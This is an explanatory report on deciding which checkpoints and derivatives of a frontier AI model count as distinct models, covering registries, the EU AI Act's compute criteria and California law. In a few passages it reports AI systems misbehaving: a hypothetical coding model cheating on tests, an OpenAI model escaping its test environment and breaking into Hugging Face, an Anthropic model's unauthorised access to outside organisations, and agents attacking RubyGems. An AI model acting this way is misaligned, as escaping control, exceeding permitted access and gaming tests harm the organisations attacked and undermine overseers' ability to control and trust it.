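# Which checkpoints and derivatives of a frontier AI model count as distinct models

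## What a developer saves, and why it matters what counts as one model

A large language model is a neural network made up of an architecture, which is a fixed arrangement of calculations, and weights, or parameters, which are a very long list of numbers whose values come from training. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews 896 academic papers and more than 80 policy and standards documents and arrives at nearly the same definition. It defines a model as trained parameters plus architecture, and a system as the model plus the interface and other components around it.

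That definition is hard to apply in practice because a developer changes the weights constantly and keeps many of the results. The developer of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, can end up with thousands of sets of weights that share an architecture and most of their history. A few reach customers. The developer has to decide which sets need their own assessment and documents, and which are versions of one model.

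### From pre-training to release

The Chinese developer DeepSeek describes the whole process in unusual detail in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The larger of its two V4 models, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. Its training began with pre-training, the long first stage that builds general abilities, on 33 trillion tokens (word fragments). During this stage, the training software kept adjusting the weights so that the model predicted the next token a little better. The smaller V4-Flash shares V4-Pro's design but had a separate pre-training run, on 32 trillion tokens.

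Regulators measure training in floating-point operations, or FLOP: single additions or multiplications. For a dense model, where every parameter takes part in processing every token, the European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, gives this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token: two to make the model's prediction and four to work out how to correct the weights. For one of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, the training compute is 6 × 3.8×10⁹ × 3.3×10¹² ≈ 7.5×10²² FLOP.

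V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, so P is about 49 billion and the estimate is about 9.7×10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters would overstate it more than thirtyfold.

A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. The two methods rarely agree exactly. The formula gives 1.1×10²⁴ FLOP for the main pre-training stage of the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, a fully open model led by the Allen Institute for AI. The chip counts and running times reported in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) give about 1.4×10²⁴, partly because the times include crashes and restarts. The Commission accepts estimates within 30 per cent.

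During the run, the training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at one moment, usually to limit the work lost in a crash. Saving more often reduces that loss but takes more time. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the report on a trillion-parameter model called Ling-1T, derives the best interval in minutes as √(2,880 × S / F), where S is the number of minutes one save takes and F is the number of failures per day. If a save takes 48 seconds and the cluster fails once a day, the best interval is 48 minutes, or 30 checkpoints a day. The Ling-1T team used this interval.

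As *DataStates-LLM* (2026) explains, most of a checkpoint of this sort is optimiser state, which consists of running statistics on every parameter. The software needs these statistics to resume training. Deleting them makes the file much smaller but doesn't change the model.

The checkpoints of one run also don't always form a single sequence. V4's training was unstable, and when the error jumped, DeepSeek's software went back to a slightly earlier state and continued from there with a different routing method, so later checkpoints don't build on the abandoned steps.

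Pre-training yields a base model, which continues text but does not yet work well as an assistant. Post-training then changes the weights again. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples, typically requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, a grader or an automatic check scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. DeepSeek did both separately for mathematics, coding, agent tasks and other domains, which produced more than ten specialist models. It combined these into the final V4-Pro by distillation, which means training one model (the student) to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher). The student wrote its own text, and training moved its probabilities for each next token towards those of the specialist teachers.

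Even a smaller project produces many branches. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues ran one stage of base training twice in parallel and merged the results. They tried four learning rates (which set the size of each correction to the weights) for supervised fine-tuning. After the first release, they continued their best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days and published the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. Two pre-training runs, one for each model size, led to 14 named models, and the team also released the intermediate checkpoints.

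### What changes in each kind of derivative

A derivative is any model made from an existing model's weights or outputs. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) classifies 48 techniques for adapting a trained model, partly by how much of the model's structure each one affects. Of the six dimensions, this is the most useful for a registry because it separates changes a developer can undo from changes that produce a new model.

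| Item | How a developer makes it | What physically changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | Trains an existing model further, on examples or by reinforcement learning | All the weights, or a chosen part of them |
| Adapter | Trains a small set of added weights, often by low-rank adaptation (LoRA) | Nothing in the original; removing the adapter restores the old behaviour |
| Distilled student | Trains one model to imitate another's outputs | The student's weights; the teacher stays as it was |
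| Merge | Combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging | Potentially all the weights, with no further training |
| Quantised copy | Stores weights at lower numerical precision, to make the model cheaper to run | The precision of the weights, through rounding |
| New software around the model (not a derivative) | Changes the prompt, the tools or the way of sampling answers | None of the weights |

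Two less common operations also change the weights. Unlearning tries to remove particular knowledge from a model, and pruning cuts out parts of the network to make it smaller.

Some real cases don't fit neatly into the table. An adapter is a separate file until the developer permanently adds it to the original weights, which produces an ordinary fine-tune. Afdideh and colleagues call merges "lineage-opaque" because nobody can attribute a merged model's behaviour to any single parent. Quantisation sometimes happens during training. DeepSeek rounded V4's expert weights to four bits during post-training so that the model could adapt to the loss of precision. The optimiser kept updating a 32-bit master copy, so the weights being trained were never numerically identical to the ones used to answer users.

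The bottom row causes the most confusion, because software alone can change a model's scores greatly. V4-Pro has three reasoning modes. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, it scores 7.7 per cent in the mode without extended reasoning and 37.7 per cent with the same weights in "Think Max" mode, which adds an instruction to the system prompt and leaves room for far longer reasoning.

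Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, list prompting, tool use and sampling methods among the things that leave the model itself unchanged. That is sensible for counting models, but a developer who tests only a model's weakest mode learns little about its strongest one. Activation steering, which adds a signal to the network's internal calculations while it runs, is one disputed case. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat it as a system-level technique, whereas Afdideh and colleagues include it among their 48 ways of adapting a model.

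### What a registry is for

A registry is the developer's internal list of its models, with facts about each and links between them. Commercial and open-source registry software already exists. According to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), teams move trained checkpoints from their experiment logs into a registry, which manages versions, life-cycle stages and readiness for deployment. The registry also comes to include adapters, student models and merged models, alongside the originals.

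The most basic use of a count is to know which models exist, and even careful developers make mistakes about this. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) compared the files of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, by their hashes, short fingerprints that change if a file changes. The main version of the 13-billion-parameter base model matched two other entries. One was labeled as a pre-training checkpoint after 1.87 trillion tokens and the other as a checkpoint from the later mid-training stage, so at least one label is almost certainly wrong.

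One name can also refer to two models. *CertClaim* (2026) cites a notice in which DeepSeek announced that requests for "deepseek-v4-flash" would temporarily go to V4.1-Flash, its newer model. A customer who kept requesting the same name was then using different weights. A registry therefore needs to record both the name a customer requests and the checkpoint used to respond.

A registry also links each test result to the item tested. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) argues that a measurement on one checkpoint does not describe the next retrained version, although people tend to assume it does when that link is missing. EU law requires providers of high-risk AI systems to declare an accuracy level, and for a retrained system the paper interprets that level as a property of the training recipe. A developer that takes this view has to record the recipe along with the checkpoint.

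The registry should also record permissions. To test what a model could do at worst, researchers may train a variant without the usual refusals. The team that ships products should not have access to that variant, and someone has to be able to look up which one it is.

The last use is tracing faults, which depends on lineage, the record of which models and model-generated data an item came from. Suppose DeepSeek discovered that its coding specialist had learned to cheat on tests. The final product, V4-Pro, learned from that specialist, so the engineers would want to check V4-Pro, then every fine-tune of it, then any student that learned from those. They can do this in an afternoon if somebody recorded the links at the time. Without that record, they may be unable to trace a fault in a merged model, because behaviour alone will not identify which parent caused it.

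### Recording an item and treating it as a distinct model

The developer has to make two decisions that are easy to confuse: whether to record an item at all, and whether to treat it as a distinct model, with its own assessment and documents. It can instead record the item as a model version, which is a variant of an existing distinct model.

Software engineers already distinguish new models from new versions and copies. *Gypscie* (2026) describes a system for managing AI models across several platforms that makes this distinction. A minor code rewrite that leaves the model's structure and way of learning unchanged produces a new version, while the same file on a second platform is a copy. The system tracks all three, but nobody would want a new safety assessment for the copy.

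Software can record each version automatically when it saves the file, but counting a version as a distinct model brings duties, some of them legal. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider a provider that already complies with the documentation duties of the EU's AI Act and starts work on a new version. They ask which changes would create a separate object, to which those duties would apply again.

Proposals for government registries show how much the two decisions can differ. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes minimal national registries, in which developers would group models into families and keep information up to date only for the most capable model on each measured dimension. This may be enough for a government that wants a rough picture of the frontier, but it would be useless to an engineer looking for the source of a fault, which may be a mediocre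 specialist model that never led on any of those dimensions.

Counting too few or too many models as distinct causes problems. If the developer counts too few, an old assessment gets applied to a changed model. For example, a fine-tune could give a model much greater skill with chemical or biological weapons knowledge, and if the registry lists it as a version of its parent, the parent's reassuring test results will seem to cover it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) suggests, as one possible criterion, regulating a modified model when the conditions behind the original safety case, the structured argument that a model is safe enough to use, no longer hold. It also notes that somebody has to evaluate the modified model to find out whether they hold, and can do so only once the modification is finished.

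If too many checkpoints count as distinct models, the important ones are easy to miss. At Ling-1T's rate of saving, the 47 days that Olmo 3's larger model spent in base training would produce about 1,400 checkpoints, nearly all almost identical to the ones before and after them. No developer could assess each one seriously. A team required to do so would soon reuse the previous report with a new date, even for the one checkpoint that did behave differently.

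Grouping models too coarsely is the more harmful of the two errors when the developer's records are also thin. A developer can split a group later, when a test reveals a difference, only if it logged each item and its lineage. So there is a good case for recording almost everything and being selective about which items count as distinct models, though it is hard to decide how selective to be.

Pacchiardi and colleagues, external experts who wrote for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, conclude that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one. They compare the problem to the ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after its owner has replaced every plank. Measurements can show how much a model's behaviour has changed, but the threshold for calling it a different model is a policy choice that depends on the threshold's purpose.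 A safety team that wants to know whether last month's tests still hold would set it where capabilities change, however little compute the change took. A regulator needs a rule that people can apply before they start training, so the Commission's guidelines look at compute, with an indicative criterion of one third of the original model's. A fine-tune that restores a dangerous skill with little compute would therefore count as a different model for the safety team but fall far below the Commission's threshold.

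## The European rule: one model per pre-training run, and the one-third criterion

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, which is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model is classed as having systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, the provider must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the weights against theft. These duties apply to each model, but the Act doesn't explain when a changed model becomes a new one. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, says only that models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models".

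The European Commission, which enforces these duties through its AI Office, changed its position in 2025 on what counts as a new model. Under its April draft, a provider could create a new model by changing its old one enough. Under the final guidelines from July, a provider can do so only with a new pre-training run, but an outside company can still create a new model by heavily modifying an existing one.

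### The April 2025 draft

The EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* divided a provider's models into "distinct models" and "model versions". Under the draft, every large pre-training run produced a distinct model. A modification of an existing model produced one only if it used more compute than a fixed threshold. The draft set two thresholds because the AI Act has two sets of duties.

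For the ordinary duties, the threshold was a third of the compute at which the AI Office would presume a model to be general-purpose. The draft set that presumption at 10²² FLOP, so the threshold for modifications was about 3×10²¹ FLOP. For the systemic-risk duties, the threshold was a third of the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the Act itself presumes systemic risk, or about 3×10²⁴ FLOP. Everything else the provider made from the same pre-training run was a version.

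The lower threshold was very small for a frontier model. DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses about 49 billion parameters per token, so by the formula 6 × P × D, further training would reach the threshold after about 11 billion tokens, or 0.03 per cent of the 33 trillion tokens used in pre-training. Ordinary post-training would often have exceeded it. If DeepSeek had released its specialist models for mathematics and coding separately, several of them could have needed their own documentation.

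When a provider released a new version, it still had to update the existing documents and might also have to do a new risk assessment. The same two compute figures applied to companies that modified somebody else's model.

The AI Office warned that its focus on the large pre-training run was especially likely to change. The final text made the pre-training run more important and removed the thresholds for the provider's own modifications.

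### The July 2025 guidelines

The European Commission published the guidelines on 18 July 2025. Under them, a model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run, which the Commission defines as the foundational run on a large amount of data that builds the model's general capabilities. If the provider later changes the model, or has someone else change it on its behalf, the result still counts as the same model, whether the change comes before or after release. The Commission chose this broad meaning of "model" because providers repeatedly distil, quantise and merge their models, which makes it hard to say where one model ends.

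The law firm Orrick, which compares the two texts in *EU Commission* (2025), reads this to mean that later development by the original provider never creates a new model. This reading makes counting easy in most cases. DeepSeek's two pre-training runs produced two models, V4-Pro and V4-Flash. The 14 named models in the Olmo 3 family come from two pre-training runs and would also count as two.

But the rule doesn't limit later training. A provider could train last year's weights on another 30 trillion tokens of broad data and argue that the result is still last year's model. The Commission could reply that such a long run is foundational, but the guidelines don't specify when continued training becomes a new pre-training run. The April draft did include a threshold for this case.

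By contrast, an outside company that modifies a model, known as a downstream modifier, becomes the provider of the modified model only if its work causes what the Commission calls a "significant change" in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under the one-third criterion, the Commission expects such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

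The Commission calls the one-third criterion indicative, so a modification below it could still cause a significant change. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission will still base its enforcement on the guidelines, and it promises to look at each case. Its question-and-answer page is less careful, telling modifiers that they become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they exceed one third. A company that read only that page would think that compute alone determines whether it becomes a provider.

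It can also be unclear who made the modification, because many customers fine-tune a model through the provider's interface and never hold the weights. The European Commission treats control over the weights as an important factor, so such a fine-tune may count as the provider's own work and not create a new model.

A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only the modification and the new training data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model has it too. The modifier then has to notify the Commission within two weeks and take on the full systemic-risk duties.

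### Why the threshold is relative

The fixed figures of the April draft gave way to a fraction of the original model's compute. The argument for this follows from the compute formula. A fine-tune normally leaves the number of parameters, P, unchanged, so P cancels out when the modification's compute is divided by the original's:

(6 × P × D of the modification) / (6 × P × D of the original) = D of the modification / D of the original

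For this simple kind of training, a modifier meets the criterion if it trained on more than a third as many tokens as the original provider. For V4-Pro, that is 11 trillion tokens, about a thousand times the draft's lower threshold.

With a fixed compute threshold, training on the same dataset could exceed the threshold for a large model but not for a small one, because a billion tokens take ten times as much compute on a model with ten times the parameters. The European Commission wanted to treat models of different sizes equally and avoid discouraging companies from modifying small ones.

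The Commission also explains why a modification this large should bring duties. Authorities and companies that build on the model may need to know how its properties have changed. The modifier has probably used a lot of new data, which matters for copyright. And the original provider can't reasonably foresee how the modification will affect systemic risk. These are good reasons for having a threshold, but they would support a quarter or a half equally well, and the Commission gives no calculation for one-third.

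The reasoning also assumes that more training data means more change, which is often wrong for safety because a small, well-chosen dataset can alter behaviour that a large one does not change. The Commission admits that compute is an imperfect proxy and may consider benchmarks in future. In April the EU AI Office had judged benchmarks too immature for reliable classification, and it wanted a criterion that companies could check easily. Compute is easier to check than a behavioural comparison like the one Pacchiardi and colleagues propose, which needs a finished model.

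### A worked example

If the original model was trained with 3×10²⁶ FLOP, a downstream modifier reaches the one-third threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. The Commission's sample calculation for Nvidia's H100 chip assumes a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and 50 per cent utilisation. At that rate, the modification would take 56 million chip-hours, or more than six years on 1,000 chips.

The line drops if the modifier can neither be expected to know the original figure nor estimate it. For a model with systemic risk, the modifier then uses a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP. This is thirty times lower, and the same 1,000 chips would reach it in 78 days. (For other general-purpose models the fallback is a third of 10²³, the July guidelines' new figure for presuming that a model is general-purpose.)

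So a company that spends 10²⁵ FLOP on a modification is far below the threshold if the original provider has published its compute, but at three times the threshold if outsiders can't tell what that compute was. The provider's secrecy can therefore create legal duties for its customer. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, points to the problem of unknown compute and also criticises "significant change" as vague. The Commission addresses the first problem with the fallback figure and the second only with case-by-case assessment.

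Suppose the original provider spends 2×10²⁶ FLOP on reinforcement learning. This is twice the amount that would make an outside company a provider, but it creates no new model. It brings the model's total to 5×10²⁶ FLOP, which raises the one-third threshold to about 1.7×10²⁶ FLOP for an outside company that starts from the new version.

| Change to a model trained with 3×10²⁶ FLOP | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
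|---|---|---|
| Provider fine-tunes it with 10²² FLOP | Distinct model for the ordinary duties, version for the systemic-risk duties | Same model |
| Provider adds 2×10²⁶ FLOP of reinforcement learning | Distinct model for both sets of duties | Same model |
| Provider carries out another large pre-training run | Distinct model | New model |
| Outside company uses 10²⁵ FLOP and knows the original figure | Company becomes a provider | Below the line |
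| Outside company uses 10²⁵ FLOP and can't know or estimate the original figure | Company becomes a provider | Above the line |
| Outside company uses 1.5×10²⁶ FLOP | Company becomes a provider | Above the line |

The case in the last row is rare in practice. The European Commission acknowledges that few current modifications may meet the criterion and calls it primarily forward-looking. Some critics think the threshold is too high, but the Commission says it is deliberately high because most developers should be able to build on existing models without heavy regulation.

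### What counts as training compute

An annex to the guidelines defines which compute counts toward these figures. For a model without systemic risk, training compute is the compute that contributes directly to updating the weights. For a model that has or might have systemic risk, the provider uses a broader cumulative figure, which generally covers all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

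The cumulative figure includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data the provider throws away. In the Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten has to count the compute for all 100. If all samples have the same length, and it takes two operations per parameter to generate a token and six to train on one, then generating the 100 samples takes 200 units of compute and training on ten takes 60. The total is more than four times the training compute alone. Reinforcement learning also produces many answers for each useful correction, so the simple ratio of token counts is a poor guide there.

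If a provider merges models, or starts training from existing weights, the compute behind those weights counts as well. Several things can stay out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- evaluations and red-teaming, where testers try to make a model misbehave;
- research that helps only through what people learn from it;
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers in reinforcement learning;
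- training the teacher in distillation.

Leaving out the teacher's training compute fits badly with the general rule, since that training plainly contributes to what the student can do. The omission matters for V4-Pro, whose pre-training took about 9.7×10²⁴ FLOP by the formula, only 3×10²³ short of the 10²⁵ threshold at which systemic risk is presumed. On a literal reading, the compute used to train the specialist models that DeepSeek distilled into V4-Pro doesn't count, even though V4-Pro got its specialist skills from them. The compute V4-Pro used to generate text during distillation, and to train on that text, probably does count. Whether V4-Pro crosses the threshold may therefore depend on how DeepSeek classifies the stages of its post-training.

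The 30 per cent margin that the Commission allows in these estimates matters more for a threshold based on a ratio, because errors in the two figures can combine. If both figures are off by 30 per cent in opposite directions, a reported ratio of one third could mean a true ratio as low as about 0.18 or as high as about 0.62. The criterion can therefore separate light fine-tuning from massive retraining, but it can't settle cases where the reported ratio is close to one third.

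### Repeated changes, students and merges

The guidelines don't explain how to count successive modifications. If a company fine-tunes the model in the example four times, at 3×10²⁵ FLOP each, no single step reaches 10²⁶, but together they use 1.2×10²⁶. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) advises companies to keep a running total, because the Act and the guidelines emphasise cumulative compute and the whole lifecycle. This advice is sensible for one company but less helpful when four companies each modify the previous one's model. If each compares its compute only with that of the model it received, three successive modifications of just under one third would more than double the total compute without making any modifier a provider.

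The July guidelines also dropped a related rule from the April draft. Suppose a model took 9×10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the Act doesn't presume systemic risk, and an outside company adds 2×10²⁴, bringing the total above 10²⁵. Under the draft, the company would automatically have become the provider of a model with systemic risk. The EU AI Office sensibly argued that nobody would have assessed the original model for systemic risk, since it was below the threshold. Under the July guidelines, the company has no duties by the one-third criterion, because it used only 22 per cent as much compute as the original training. The Commission could still find a significant change in systemic risk or designate the model itself.

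Distillation raises a different problem, because a student model need not share any weights with its teacher. If a provider trains a small model from random weights on its large model's outputs, the training could count as further development of the large model or as a new pre-training run. A long run on broad data looks more like a new pre-training run, but the guidelines mention distillation among the techniques that blur the boundaries of a single model.

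When an outside company trains such a student, it hasn't modified the teacher, so the one-third criterion doesn't obviously apply. The student counts as a model in its own right, and the question is whether it is general-purpose. Suppose a teacher with 49 billion active parameters generates a trillion tokens, and the company trains a student with 7 billion parameters on them. Generating the tokens takes 9.8×10²² FLOP, and training the student takes 4.2×10²². Under the narrower definition, only the training seems to count, so the student falls below the 10²³ FLOP threshold for general-purpose models. The Commission can still treat it as general-purpose if testing shows that it performs a wide range of tasks competently.

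Merging two models by averaging their weights takes almost no compute, so a merge could never reach the one-third threshold if only that compute counted. However, the annex also includes the compute used to train any weights that go into a merged model. Suppose a base model took 6×10²⁴ FLOP to train, and two fine-tunes of it took another 10²⁴ FLOP each. If a company treats a merge of the two as a modification of one of them, and the other's full 7×10²⁴ FLOP counts as compute used for the modification, the ratio is 1, which is three times the threshold.

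The cumulative compute for this merge is also uncertain because the annex doesn't address shared ancestry. Counting the shared base once gives 8×10²⁴ FLOP, below the threshold for the systemic-risk presumption, while adding the two models' totals gives 1.4×10²⁵, above it. Counting the base once is more sensible, since its developer uses that compute only once. A provider can do so only if its registry records the lineage of both models.

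The guidelines don't specify who is responsible for a modification below the threshold. Orrick concludes that responsibility implicitly stays with the original provider, unless the modifier markets the model under its own name. The original provider may not know about the change, and the Act doesn't require the modifier to report it. Orrick therefore recommends contracts that require modifiers to report changes and allow audits. Such contracts work poorly for open models, because the provider can lose the Act's open-source exemptions if its licence has too many conditions.

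### Changes within one model: the Code of Practice

When two items count as the same model, the provider still has to look at both. The European Commission expects providers to keep documentation current throughout the model's lifecycle and to assess systemic risk continuously, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out the details. It is voluntary, and providers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act.

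All signatories promise to update their Model Documentation when relevant information changes, "including in relation to updated versions of the same model", as Orrick quotes it. Signatories with systemic-risk models also write a Safety and Security Model Report, which explains why they consider the model's risks acceptable. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, they submit this report to the AI Office.

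Under the Code, a signatory must update the Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification no longer holds. The trigger can be further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities or tendencies, or something outside the weights, such as new tools, more compute at the time of use or a serious incident. If the signatory changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. It must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

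One exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must normally have gone through the full risk assessment already, with an acceptable result, and the signatory must know enough about it to make the comparison. The new model qualifies for a given risk if three conditions hold:

- the signatory foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen;
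- the new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences;
- the signatory knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would increase the risk.

A model that passes can have a lighter assessment, for example without independent external evaluators.

A quantised copy may well pass this test. A fine-tune with weaker refusals should fail it even if its benchmark scores stay the same, because the signatory knows the safeguards have changed. The provider in the worked example, which added 2×10²⁶ FLOP of reinforcement learning, still has only one model but would almost certainly need a new assessment before release. In effect, a provider keeps one set of documents for each pre-training run and has to revisit it when the risk changes.

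This arrangement works better for safety than the counting rule alone, but it relies on the signatory to notice that its old justification has failed, and the Model Report applies only to models with systemic risk. Companies that don't sign the Code have to show compliance in another way. The European Commission warns them to expect more requests for information, including about modifications throughout a model's lifecycle. A provider that records only one entry per pre-training run couldn't answer a request about those modifications.

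The Act applies a different rule to high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, whose provider can create a new system by updating the existing one. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains that an update does this if the initial conformity assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. General-purpose models have no such initial assessment, so there is no approved baseline for comparison. A new version of a language model may therefore be the same model for its developer and still turn a recruitment tool built on it into a new system.

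### Models used only inside the company

The Act's definition of general-purpose models excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But the European Commission considers a model to have reached the market, even without a public release, if the company uses it internally for work that its products or services for others can't do without, or that affects people's rights in the EU. An unreleased model that runs part of a paid service would be an example.

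Purely internal use is more contentious. The recital quoted in the EU AI Office's draft exempts a provider's own model if its internal use is not essential to a product for others and does not affect anyone's rights, but it also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A recital helps to interpret the articles but is not binding, so it can't by itself override the research exemption.

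The legal commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), published on the Chinese news site Huxiu, argues that this leaves a structural gap. The Act's definitions tie most duties to placing a model on the market, but some of the most worrying behaviour happens before then. The commentary gives the example of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment during internal testing in summer 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

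The broad meaning of "model" partly closes this gap. An internal checkpoint from the same pre-training run as a released product belongs to a model already on the market, so the lifecycle duties should cover it. That would include a variant without refusals that the developer keeps for testing. A model from a new, unreleased pre-training run isn't covered in this way, but the provider must still notify the Commission of a coming systemic-risk model once it can foresee that training will cross 10²⁵ FLOP, which may be before training ends. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

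Public testing before release is another borderline case. CERRE describes developers putting unreleased models on public comparison sites, offering private previews to selected customers, or randomly sending some users' requests to an updated version. The Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market, but not "testing in real-world conditions". High-risk systems have a regulated route for such tests, but general-purpose models seem to have none. Under the pre-training-run rule, this uncertainty mainly affects models from new runs, because an updated version of a released model is part of a model already on the market.

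### Revisions and enforcement since August 2026

The July 2025 text still appears to be current. The European Commission's page listed no other version in May 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from 30 July, gives two dates for the guidelines, in April and July 2026, but the content it describes matches the 2025 text, so the dates are probably mistakes. The update also covers the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amends the AI Act. The changes it lists mostly concern high-risk systems, watermarking and a ban on apps that create fake nude images, and none affects how models are counted.

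The Commission has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August and asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions about their extra duties. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, wanted to know how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give external evaluators and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright.

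In October Virkkunen disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, connects them to the Hugging Face break-in and to an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had decided that the documents the two companies provided voluntarily were insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal incident report about a separate attack by its agents on the software repository RubyGems, and that the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be to require one.

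In the questions reported so far, no provider has been asked to list its checkpoints or defend its count of models, so neither the pre-training-run rule nor the one-third criterion has been tested publicly. A recall could test them. In September a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). If "model" means everything from one pre-training run, a recall could cover every version, including those without the fault, unless the order named a particular one. The Commission declined to say which model versions are available in the EU.

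## How American laws define a model and its derivatives

American legislators have mostly tried to define which models are powerful enough to regulate, and have written much less about when a changed model becomes a new one. The most detailed attempt, a California bill from 2024, never became law. The laws that California and New York passed afterwards use a simpler definition, which covers fine-tunes of a very large model but not small models trained to imitate it.

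### California's vetoed bill, SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* applied to "covered models", meaning those whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. It also had a category for things made from them, the "covered model derivative". Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, set out its four kinds:

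- an unmodified copy of a covered model;
- a copy that someone changed after training by a method other than fine-tuning;
- a copy that someone fine-tuned with less than 3×10²⁵ operations;
- a copy combined with other software.

If the fine-tuning took 3×10²⁵ operations or more and cost over $10 million, the result was a separate covered model. So the bill roughly distinguished between distinct models and model versions, with compute as the dividing line.

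Most of the derivatives in a developer's registry would have fit one of this scheme's categories. A quantised copy and a merge of two covered models both fall under changes other than fine-tuning. An agent built by giving the model tools is a copy combined with other software. That breadth suits a law meant to cover copies of a dangerous model wherever they are used, but a developer who adopted the same definition for a registry would need an entry for every product built on the model.

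As Pistillo and Villalobos report it, the clause on light fine-tuning applied only to fine-tuning that used less than 3×10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a cheaper fine-tune was neither a covered model nor a derivative. This was presumably a drafting mistake, since cheap fine-tunes are by far the most common kind.

California's limit of 3×10²⁵ FLOP was fixed, while the European limit is one third of the original model's compute. California's limit equalled 10 per cent of the original compute for a model trained with 3×10²⁶ FLOP, and 3 per cent for one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. It was below the European limit for every covered model, and the gap widened as models grew.

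A fixed limit is easier to apply, because a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model needs to know only whether the original is covered and how much compute its own fine-tuning used. But like the fixed thresholds in the European draft, it treats large and small models unequally. Training on 5 trillion tokens would have turned a model with 500 billion active parameters into a derivative (1.5×10²⁵ FLOP), but one with a trillion into a new covered model (3×10²⁵ FLOP). Because the limit could become outdated, the bill required a state agency to update it from 2027.

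Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he questioned whether the law should depend on cost and computation rather than on an evaluation of a system's actual risks.

### SB 53 and the "substantially modified version"

A year later Newsom signed *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53. It regulates "frontier models" and has no category for derivatives. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks.

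The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. If a developer pre-trains a model with 9×10²⁵ FLOP and then spends 2×10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1×10²⁶ and the result is a frontier model, although the base model was not. SB 1047 would not have covered this model, because it counted fine-tuning only when the starting model was itself covered.

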